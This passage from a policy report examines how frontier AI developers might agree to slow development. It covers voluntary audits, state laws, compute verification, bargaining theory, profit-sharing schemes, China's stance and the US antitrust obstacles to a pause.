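A company can meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The promise about the board committee is weaker still, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

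The Accord also does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A firm might audit controls it had helped to design, or agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment. Desai's company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the Accord does leave these questions open.

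The planned Standards Authority could fill the gap by certifying auditors. But the companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December, and the Authority may not open until 2027.

Even a perfect audit under the Accord would not show that developers were pacing their work, because a company could satisfy every control announced so far while advancing as fast as it liked. Those controls concern whether models stay aligned and keep out of computer systems they should not enter.

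### What state laws add

Three American states have made some of these duties compulsory for large frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's law (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) and Illinois's law (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026) take effect at the start of 2027.

| | Legal force | Main duties | Outside audit |
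|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal team, controls and board review | Yes, with no date for finishing it |
| Standards Authority | Planned | Common standards for tests and incident reports | By auditors the body certifies |
| California | Law | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York | Law from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
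| Illinois | Law from 2027 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 |

California's law also requires large developers to regularly send a state office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including unreleased models. This gives the state information that competitors and customers do not have, but the developers still write the assessments.

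In California a company can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. The company can still revise the framework if it publishes and explains the change. Under a law of this kind, Anthropic could still have withdrawn its pause commitment in February 2026, but it would have had to do so openly, as it did anyway.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum is $1 million for each violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. Lawsuits and lost customers after a public violation might cost a company more than the fine.

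None of the three laws limits how fast a developer may advance. They could still help an agreement that sets such a limit, because a false statement to a state authority carries more legal risk than one to a rival.

### Should developers write their own rules?

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know their systems better than any agency does and can update rules more quickly. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) points out that AI companies already have internal safety systems, and proposes adding independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government, Londono (2026) considers the Accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

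Critics object that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. They could make the rules too weak, for example by leaving out any limit on speed, or too expensive for others to follow. A $10 million audit is trivial for Google but could be unaffordable for a new company. Desai also warns against a process that shuts out smaller developers. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI.

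How much of the work of setting standards AI companies should do themselves depends partly on the task. Their engineers are probably the best people to design a test for dangerous hacking ability, but they are poorly placed to decide what score is acceptable, because a strict threshold would delay their own products. A standards body could give that decision to people with no stake in the companies.

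Governments can also contribute expertise without writing binding rules. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing organisation, offers to help developers work out best practice that could later inform formal standards. The institute has tested frontier models for three years and does not sell models itself.

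### Insuring one another

Under another proposal, rival developers would jointly own a mutual insurer and so pay for each other's failures. The insurer would inspect each developer before agreeing to cover it. American nuclear operators already own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers their plants' safety ratings when it sets premiums.

If five equal developers share all losses and one of them causes $10 billion of damage, each pays $2 billion. This gives the other four good reason to insist on inspections beforehand. But the developer at fault also pays $2 billion instead of $10 billion, so it has less reason to be careful. The insurer therefore has to charge careless members more or refuse to cover them.

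Such an insurer might be good at reducing ordinary accidents. It could do less about a disaster that cost more than all its members together could pay, and charging members for accidents would not set a limit on how fast they develop AI. It would also need reliable information about its members, so it would face the same technical problems as any other inspector.

### Accounting for computing power

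Most research on technical verification deals with agreements between states, but much of it applies to companies too. Baker and colleagues divide the task into two parts. The first is to check whether a party accurately described its declared uses of computing power and whether those uses complied with the rules. The second is to check whether the party also used computing power that it did not declare.

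An inspector can approach the second question much as an accountant would. A known number of chips running for a known time can do a limited number of operations. If the declared work adds up to much less than that limit, the developer has to explain the difference.

An inspector can answer the first question by repeating part of the work. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was training. The developer would keep enough information to show how it had produced that model, and the inspector would check that this information matched the chip's record.

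These checks need not reveal trade secrets to a rival. A developer can give the inspector a hash of its records, a short code computed from them that changes if anyone alters even one character. The hash reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it lets the inspector detect whether the developer has rewritten the records later. The inspector can then rerun selected pieces of the work on a small group of computers that both sides have examined, and tell the rival only whether the developer passed.

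Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence. Satellite images and public records can supplement them.

| Method | What it involves | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Usable now |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Usable now |
| National intelligence | Governments gather information secretly | In use, but not open to companies |
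| Satellite images and public records | Analysts look for large data centres | Work now for large sites |
| Records made by the chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Related security features are common, but their use for verification is unproven |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Proposed, with hard technical problems left |
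| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total computation and compare it with the declared total | Proposed, with hard technical problems left |

The methods that depend on people need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Whistleblowing depends heavily on how many people know about a violation. If 50 people know, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If only five know, the chance falls to about 10%. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may need to know about a violation, so whistleblowers could become a weaker safeguard.

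The hardware-based methods could be much more precise, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Records made by chips are a particular problem for companies, because the inspector has to trust whoever designed the chip. Nvidia sells to many rival companies and might be acceptable to all of them. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so its competitors would want someone else to examine those chips.

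The cost of verification is also uncertain. An inspector who repeats only a sample of the work would need much less extra computing power than OpenAI's own monitoring does, but the devices and secure buildings would add to the cost. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot programmes, which companies could run voluntarily. The verification methods would take time to build, so developers who expect to want an agreement in a few years have a reason to start testing them now.

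### Finding hidden chips

None of this helps if a developer has chips that the inspector does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding such chips the part of verification most likely to fail as limits on computation get lower. They measure the size of a site in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip.

Satellites can mostly find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and usually has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on one study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

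Ownership records help account for AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had located only about 15% of all the chips, because it had looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

How much this matters depends on the limit. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. The times below show how long a hidden site would take to reach different limits at this rate.

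| Limit on training | 100,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10²⁶ operations | 1 month | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3 days | 1 month | 9.5 months |

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare limit training runs to anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the lower limits would be far harder to enforce. At 10²⁷, inspectors would need to worry mainly about very large sites, which are difficult to hide, but at 10²⁵ they would have to find sites that look like ordinary buildings.

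Companies should generally find it harder than states to hide chips, because they deal with landlords, lenders, tax authorities and shareholders. An auditor can also ask chip makers and cloud providers what they sold. A company might still rent computing power through a partner, so an agreement would have to cover partners as well.

### An example: two developers agree to a limit

Suppose developers A and B agree that neither will use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any one model next year. They jointly hire an auditor, who will tell each of them only whether the other has complied.

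Developers A and B first have to agree on which computation counts toward the limit. If the limit covered only pretraining, a developer could move much of the work into reinforcement learning. California's definition of a frontier model avoids this by counting later training as well. A and B also have to decide whether to count the computation that an older model uses to write training material for the new one. If they don't settle this, A can use more computation than the limit was meant to allow without breaking it.

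A then declares that it has 300,000 H100-equivalents. It will use 100,000 of them to train one model for 200 days and the other 200,000 to serve customers. At 40% of their maximum speed, the training chips will do

100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 17,280,000 ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁶ operations

which is within the limit. A regularly gives the auditor hashes of its training records.

The auditor visits the data centres, counts the chips and checks the count against purchase records. Confirming what the other 200,000 chips are doing is harder. If A secretly moved a quarter of them to the training run for the whole period, the total would rise to about 1.04 × 10²⁷ and break the limit. The auditor can compare these chips' activity with customers' bills and look at how much data the chips exchange, since large training runs usually need fast connections.

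*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes limits on those connections as a promising way to permit ordinary use while blocking large training runs, but with many drawbacks. The method works best for blocking pretraining, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look much like serving customers.

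The auditor also repeats part of the declared training. If A has divided the run into 10,000 pieces, repeating 100 of them takes about 1% of the original computation. The auditor chooses them at random after receiving the hashes. If A has falsified 3% of the pieces, the chance of picking at least one false piece is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If A has falsified only 0.5%, the chance is about 39%. The comparison needs some tolerance because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and a developer could try to keep falsified results within that tolerance.

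Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that A never declared. Only the accounts can, and they are never exact. Suppose the auditor cannot explain 5% of what A's 300,000 chips could have done, or about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations. Adding all the unexplained operations to A's declared run would still leave A under the limit. But if A had declared 9.5 × 10²⁶, they could have put it over the limit. Developers could avoid many disputes by leaving a margin below the limit that is larger than the likely error in the accounts.

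If a dispute arises anyway, A might say that the missing operations were failed experiments, which are common. The auditor could ask for more records, interview staff or inspect another site, but A's training run would add another 10²⁶ operations every 30 days while it did so. The agreement should therefore specify whether A has to stop training during a dispute. A would fear that a requirement to stop would invite false accusations, while B would fear that A would drag out the dispute without one.

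B also has to decide how to respond when the auditor reports that A has cheated. Suppose developers cheat in 5% of inspection periods, and the auditor detects 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 10% of honest periods. Over 1,000 periods, there would be 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms would be false. If B responded to a single alarm by racing forever, the agreement would probably end because of a false alarm rather than actual cheating.

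B could wait for a second, independent check of the same accuracy. If that also raised an alarm, the chance that A had cheated would be 81%. But requiring both alarms would catch only 81% of violations, and the second check would take time. Slow detection can undermine restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so A and B would have to choose between responding quickly and being more certain.

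## Bargaining over the terms, and developers who stay outside

In the auditing example, developers A and B had already agreed on a limit. Real developers would first have to settle how strict the limit should be and who should give up more to meet it. A cap on training runs does little harm to a company that has just finished a large run, but a great deal to one about to start. So even when all the companies prefer some agreement to none, they can fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms.

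### Dividing the gains

The disagreement point is economists' term for what each party gets if talks fail. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses it to work out how two rational people would split the gains from a deal if they bargained equally well and each knew what the other wanted. The paper sets three conditions. No other available deal may be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must gain equally. And removing options they would not have chosen must not change their choice. The only deal that meets all three conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. When they can pay each other money, each usually gains the same amount.

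Suppose racing gives the leading developer 3 and the follower 1, while an agreement to pace is worth 6 in total. If the leader gets *x*, the follower gets 6 − *x*, and the product of their gains is

(*x* − 3)(5 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* is 4. The agreement creates a surplus of 2, and each firm gets half of it.

| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Agreement with the surplus split equally | 4 | 2 | 6 |
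| Agreement that lets the follower catch up, with no payment | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| The same agreement, with the follower paying 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

In the third row, pacing lets the follower catch up, so all the gains go to the follower and the leader has no reason to sign. Any payment between 0 and 2 from the follower to the leader would leave both firms better off than racing, and Nash's solution is a payment of 1.

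The disagreement point also affects how firms behave before they negotiate. If the leader could raise its racing payoff from 3 to 4, the equal split would give it 4.5 instead of 4. A company that expects talks next year therefore has a reason to buy more chips this year, and the prospect of an agreement could speed up the race for a while.

If the leader would really get 5.5 by racing, the two firms would earn 6.5 between them without a deal and only 6 with one. No deal is then worth making for them, although one might be for everyone else. The follower may be unable to tell whether the leader is telling the truth about what it would get by racing. A leader that would get 3 has a reason to exaggerate, because if it convinces the follower that the figure is 4.5, the equal split gives it 4.75.

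### Why a worthwhile deal can fail

Political scientists have studied the same problem in wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives the example of two states disputing $100. Fighting costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 on average to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon considers three reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal: private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

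Private information can prevent a deal because each side gains by overstating its strength. Suppose the follower can make one offer and doesn't know whether the leader's payoff from racing is 3 or 4.5. If the follower offers slightly more than 4.5, the leader will accept and the follower keeps almost 1.5. If it offers slightly more than 3, it keeps almost 3 when the leader accepts, but gets only 1 when the leader refuses and races. The low offer is the better gamble if the follower thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the leader's payoff is 3. But a leader that had honestly claimed 4.5 would refuse the low offer, and both firms would race even though a deal could have helped both.

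The leader may have no safe way to prove its claim. Before the war of 1904, according to Fearon, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight, but explaining how they planned to win could have made winning harder. Similarly, if an AI developer has a promising new training method, a convincing demonstration might show its rivals what to copy. An outside evaluator could confirm what the developer's unreleased models can do without revealing how they work, but it could not confirm how much money the developer would make by racing. That is the figure that matters in the negotiation, and even the developer can only guess it.

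A deal can also fail when both sides know all the facts, if one of them cannot commit to keeping its terms. Suppose that racing would give the leader 4 a year and the follower 1, and that an agreement is again worth 6 a year in total. After one year of pacing, the follower has caught up and can insist on an equal split from then on. The leader will then get 3 a year instead of the 4 it could have had by racing, so it wants compensation in the first year, while it is still ahead.

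| Later years in which the firms are level | Least the leader will accept in the first year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7, which is more than the agreement is worth |

The follower could promise to keep paying, but once it has caught up it has no reason to keep that promise. If the follower also cannot borrow against its future profits, the leader does better by racing now. Similarly, in Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power explain several bargaining failures of this kind. Frontier developers have overtaken one another within months, so they seem especially exposed to this problem.

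Companies do have one advantage over states, since courts can enforce their contracts. Two American developers could write the later payments into a contract, if competition law allowed this and a court could establish who had broken the contract. An American and a Chinese developer would have much more trouble finding a court that both had to obey. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, which applies Fearon's reasons to states, also treats commitment as the more serious difficulty.

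Fearon found indivisible stakes the least convincing of the three reasons, because the parties can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Most of what AI developers compete for is easy to divide, including revenue, shares and computing power. Control over a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage would be harder to share. The developers could draw lots for it and promise the loser compensation, but the loser would have no way to make the winner pay, so the underlying difficulty would be another commitment problem.

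### Ways to share the gains

The best-known proposal for sharing the profits of advanced AI is the windfall clause, described in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). A company that adopts the clause promises in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rate rises with the company's profits as a share of world output, much as income tax rates rise with income. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in a year when world output is $268 trillion.

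| Profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away | Amount due in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Signing costs little at the start because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at under $1 billion. They argue that this low expected cost also makes the promise legal, since American courts judge a company's gift by its expected cost when the managers agreed to it.

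The clause does little to settle a dispute between a leader and a follower, because the money goes to the public, not the rival. It could still make losing less frightening, since everyone would receive something whoever won. But a winner that keeps 90% of $5 trillion has almost as much reason to race as one that keeps it all. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss two other objections. One is that some people would rather have governments tax the profits. The clause leaves governments free to do so, and it has the advantage of needing only the consent of individual companies and being able to send money across borders. The other is that a company might evade its promise, for example through creative accounting. They think careful drafting and monitoring would help, but probably could not stop a company determined to break the promise.

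Rivals could share gains more directly by owning part of each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each firm gets 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both are reckless, while a firm that is reckless alone gets 5 and its cautious rival gets 0. If each firm gives the other a fraction *s* of its profits, a firm that is reckless alone keeps 5(1 − *s*). This is less than 4 once *s* is above 20%, so mutual caution becomes an equilibrium. Above 40%, a firm does better by being cautious even if its rival is reckless. Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, but a one-way stake gives only the investor a reason to care how the other company does. The main objection to cross-shareholdings is that they also weaken ordinary competition, because a company that owns much of its rival loses less by keeping prices high. The firms would also have to agree on what each is worth, which brings back the original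 dispute about who is stronger.

In a joint project, developers build the most advanced systems together and share the results, so none of them has to fear that the others will get there first. But combining their staff and chips could also make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes addressing this through an intermediary that arranges for developers to pool computing power and data. The intermediary charges a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress, and excludes developers that go around it. Developers would prefer this to direct deals if those are expensive to negotiate and check, and if pooling is worth much more than the fee. But someone would have to put a price on the extra risk, and no fund could compensate people killed in a catastrophe.

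A merger goes further and ends the rivalry between two companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, going from three teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 67% to 50% when enmity is full, *μ* is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. However, the remaining companies would still race each other, and a merger would put more power over a very important technology in fewer hands.

Finally, a leader could offer followers access to its models or computing power in return for their restraint. A follower could then serve its customers well without building an equally capable model. But access to a model makes distillation easier, and a follower could use the computing power to train a rival model unless somebody checked.

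This kind of sharing is central to Amodei's plan for countries in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants democracies to form a coalition whose members share chips, the equipment for making them and the economic benefits of AI, while denying the chips and equipment to adversaries. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join later if they met the coalition's standards. In Nash's terms, the plan makes agreement more valuable and worsens the disagreement point of anyone outside. But outsiders may see the denial of chips as an attack and build their own supply.

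### Does restraint by some only help the rest?

An agreement among some developers can fail because of those who never join it. If firms A and B slow down, firm C can win their customers and eventually determine how much danger everyone faces. So each firm would like the others to make an agreement while it stays out. The simplest form of the argument against partial agreements is that they only replace careful leaders with careless ones. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

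The usual reply is that a developer with a lead can use some of it. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that has gone far enough above the safety threshold stops until either safety or its rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long such a stop could last between two countries. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had halted. At the start, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this source runs out as the gap closes.

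So restraint by the leader can also slow the other developers, to the extent that they depend on the leader. How much they depend on it is uncertain, because the 81% comes from a scenario that Gan adopted, not from a measurement. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in only 4.4 months. The 12 months also shrink as both sides add chips. Two years into a pause that both sides had kept, a follower that broke away would need only 5.7 months to reach the leader.

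Gan concludes that an agreement to pause has a time limit, because each country needs time to respond if the other secretly resumes. The less time they have to respond, the more monitoring they need to deter cheating, until the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to one of them.

| Conditions in Gan's example | How long a voluntary pause can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
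| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

These figures are based on the assumptions that the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader and that the benefits of the agreement stay the same. If the follower's time also shrank as both sides added chips, the pause might not last as long. The exact months mean little, but the direction matters for anyone planning a long pause, such as the five-year halt by the United States and China in one proposal that Gan considers.

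Gan also finds that a country can make the world less safe by restraining only its own companies. One such rule is a delay before companies use new models for research, which resembles the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. In Gan's example, this delay makes the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the worldwide risk of one. This happens because the delay comes late, when capabilities are already high, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up at the most dangerous stage. Rules that spread the delay more evenly avoid much of this problem.

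The party that stays outside may also be the leader. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a state that is far enough ahead might refuse an equal treaty, though the follower could offer concessions to bring it in. Suppose winning the race is worth twice as much as an equal treaty, and losing or a disaster is worth nothing. A leader with an 80% chance of winning if no disaster occurs would still prefer the treaty if it thought the race had more than a 37.5% chance of ending in disaster. A leader that put that chance at 10% would want much more than an equal share.

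### American hold-outs and open-weight models

American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, so a leader has less time to wait for a domestic rival than for a foreign one. It is unclear which of them would refuse a binding agreement, since none has yet had one to sign. The most obvious doubt is about SpaceX, which has joined the White House Accord but not the Frontier Model Forum.

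A law could bind every American developer, including those that would rather stay out. In September 2026, however, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Fear of Chinese competition thus makes it harder to bind American developers that stay outside an agreement. Without a law, developers would have to rely on pressure from customers and insurers, or on an assurance contract that took effect only once every major American developer had signed.

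Open-weight models pose a different problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or change the model. A developer can agree to stop releasing new models, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards. gu-log (2026), summarising an essay that Anthropic published in May, describes a test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, ran the test.

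An agreement that covers open-weight developers would therefore have to apply before release. Their models are easier to inspect in one respect, because outsiders can test a published model without asking permission. Developers that depend on copying or learning from the leaders would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. The larger concern is that a pause could last long enough for them to catch up and publish a model as dangerous as the ones the leaders had held back.

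### What China has said about slowing down

Chinese officials have often called for international cooperation on AI while opposing limits on their own development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. That November, Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, warned that AI could take over much of people's work within 10 to 20 years. He said technology companies should help to defend society, but neither he nor Li offered to slow down.

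The calls for a slowdown that Americans made in September 2026 got a hostile reception in China. Amodei had said in his essay that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological ...", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms industry commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry saw no reason for a pause and promised to continue "open, inclusive" development for everyone's benefit, as reported in Russian by Darth Sahara (2026), in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*.

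Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese state newspaper, concluded that the executives wanted to protect their dominance of the market. It noted that their companies were still buying computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. Such conduct is a fair reason to doubt a promise that nobody can check. American evidence also supports part of the suspicion. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. But Anthropic has also said that a real pause would need well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries" to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

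Chinese experts interviewed in Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) still argued that the major AI powers should cooperate, and that even the winner of an AI race could not escape the technology's risks. China also published an updated framework for managing AI risks that month, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), and the US and Chinese governments soon agreed to hold talks on those risks.

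The talks do not seem to have softened the opposition to a slowdown. On 2 December 2026, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Gao wanted rules to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

It is unclear from these statements whether China objects to any slowdown or only to the terms on offer. Under Amodei's plan, a follower would have to accept limits while the leader tried to keep it behind, which is nearly the opposite of the payments that make a deal attractive in Nash's theory. A government that expects to negotiate also has a reason to sound unwilling. Gao, whose objection was broader, advises the government but does not speak for it. An American offer that combined mutual, verified limits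 with access to more chips would test China's position better, although the extra chips would also give the United States less time to respond if China broke the agreement.

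## Competition law as an obstacle

American AI developers might break the law by agreeing to slow down. American competition (antitrust) law is strict about agreements between rivals to hold back their products, because cartels use such agreements to keep prices high. The legal risk is much greater for some kinds of cooperation than for others, and people disagree about how often the law is the real reason developers don't cooperate.

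### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, because every contract restrains the people who sign it. Courts therefore forbid only unreasonable restraints and have two main ways of identifying them.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, or in themselves. If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, a court normally condemns the agreement without considering its benefits. Judges have found that such agreements nearly always harm customers, so they see little point in a long trial over each one. For most other agreements, they apply the rule of reason, examining the facts and weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

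An agreement not to build or release products looks like a limit on output. If three carmakers agreed not to launch new cars for a year, buyers would have less choice, and each company could keep selling its old cars without fear that a rival would overtake it. Three AI developers that agreed not to train stronger models for a year might have a much better reason, but a court applying the per se rule would not consider it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a considerable risk that the rule would apply to a formal agreement to pause.

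Courts sometimes make exceptions to the per se rule. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a limit on output, because sports teams have to agree on some rules before they can compete. The colleges still lost under the rule of reason. AI developers could argue that safe AI also depends on joint limits, but they would have to explain why they have been selling AI without such limits.

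Several parties can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute, and executives who join a cartel can go to prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can also sue. So can customers and competitors, who bring most antitrust cases and can win three times what they lost. A friendly administration in Washington therefore only partly protects developers.

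Triple damages can determine whether a project goes ahead. Suppose joint safety research is worth $200 million to a developer, and its lawyers see a 5% chance of losing a lawsuit over $2 billion of harm. With ordinary damages, the expected cost is $100 million and the developer joins, but tripling the damages to $6 billion raises the expected cost to $300 million, so the developer stays out.

### Why a safety defence may fail

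In the 1970s, the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that clients who chose the cheapest engineer would get badly designed structures that endangered the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

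The decision limits what counts as a benefit, even under the rule of reason. A court can consider whether an agreement helps competition, for example by making a product better or giving buyers more information. Because Congress has already decided in favour of competition, a court cannot decide that competition itself is too dangerous for an industry, which is the usual argument for a pause.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might treat frontier AI as different in kind because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the developers. Such a court might be more willing to accept pauses that are triggered by an outside test and monitored. The argument is reasonable but not entirely new. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the engineers' society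 still lost its case. Developers would have to persuade the court that the size of the danger changes the legal question.

Developers could more easily defend joint safety tests, because a court can count the tests' benefit to competition. Buyers of AI can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test gives buyers useful information and lets developers compete on safety.

### From joint tests to a signed pause

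Felstead's two papers discuss most of the main forms of cooperation. The table ranks them roughly by legal risk and includes a pause by a single firm and a pause required by law for comparison.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One firm pauses by its own choice | Very low | It has made no agreement with a rival |
| Joint testing | Low | Each firm still decides for itself what to build and sell |
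| Sharing threats, flaws and incidents | Low, if the firms leave out business plans | The information helps them protect their products |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Courts usually apply the rule of reason, but a standard can shut out competitors |
| A shared auditor whose findings stop every client | High | One firm's failed test reduces its rivals' output |
| A signed agreement to pause | Highest | The firms directly limit what they will produce |
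| A pause required by law | None under Section 1 | The firms are obeying the government, not an agreement with each other |

Details can move an activity up or down this list. Two firms that exchange test results take little legal risk, but the risk rises if they add release dates or prices, because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less fiercely without agreeing to. Felstead notes that a firm might also work out a rival's plans by testing the rival's unreleased model. This makes pacing difficult, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can sustain restraint only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough, and information about unreleased models is among the most legally sensitive they could share.

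Companies have sometimes used safety standards to exclude competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire safety association with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. A plastic conduit manufacturer brought an antitrust suit against them, and the Supreme Court let it stand. A standards body run by the leading AI developers could exclude competitors in a similar way, for instance by requiring a safety test that only its founders could afford.

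Courts can find an agreement between rival developers even if each signs a contract only with a shared auditor, provided the developers are in effect coordinating through the auditor. A federal appeals court found this kind of coordination when Apple helped five publishers raise the price of e-books. Felstead thinks an independent auditor that applied objective tests would at least give developers an argument for the rule of reason.

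Some agreements would be illegal even if the developers meant well. Developers could not agree to charge a minimum price, even to fund safety research. Anthropic and OpenAI could not agree that one would serve only businesses and the other only consumers, even if this made the race between them less intense. Mergers and cross-shareholdings come under a different law, Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids those likely to reduce competition substantially.

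In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to building AGI, and to start assisting it. This promise is harder to classify under competition law. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help. Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could amount to an agreement to restrict output, depending on its details.

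### Evidence of a pause is evidence of an agreement

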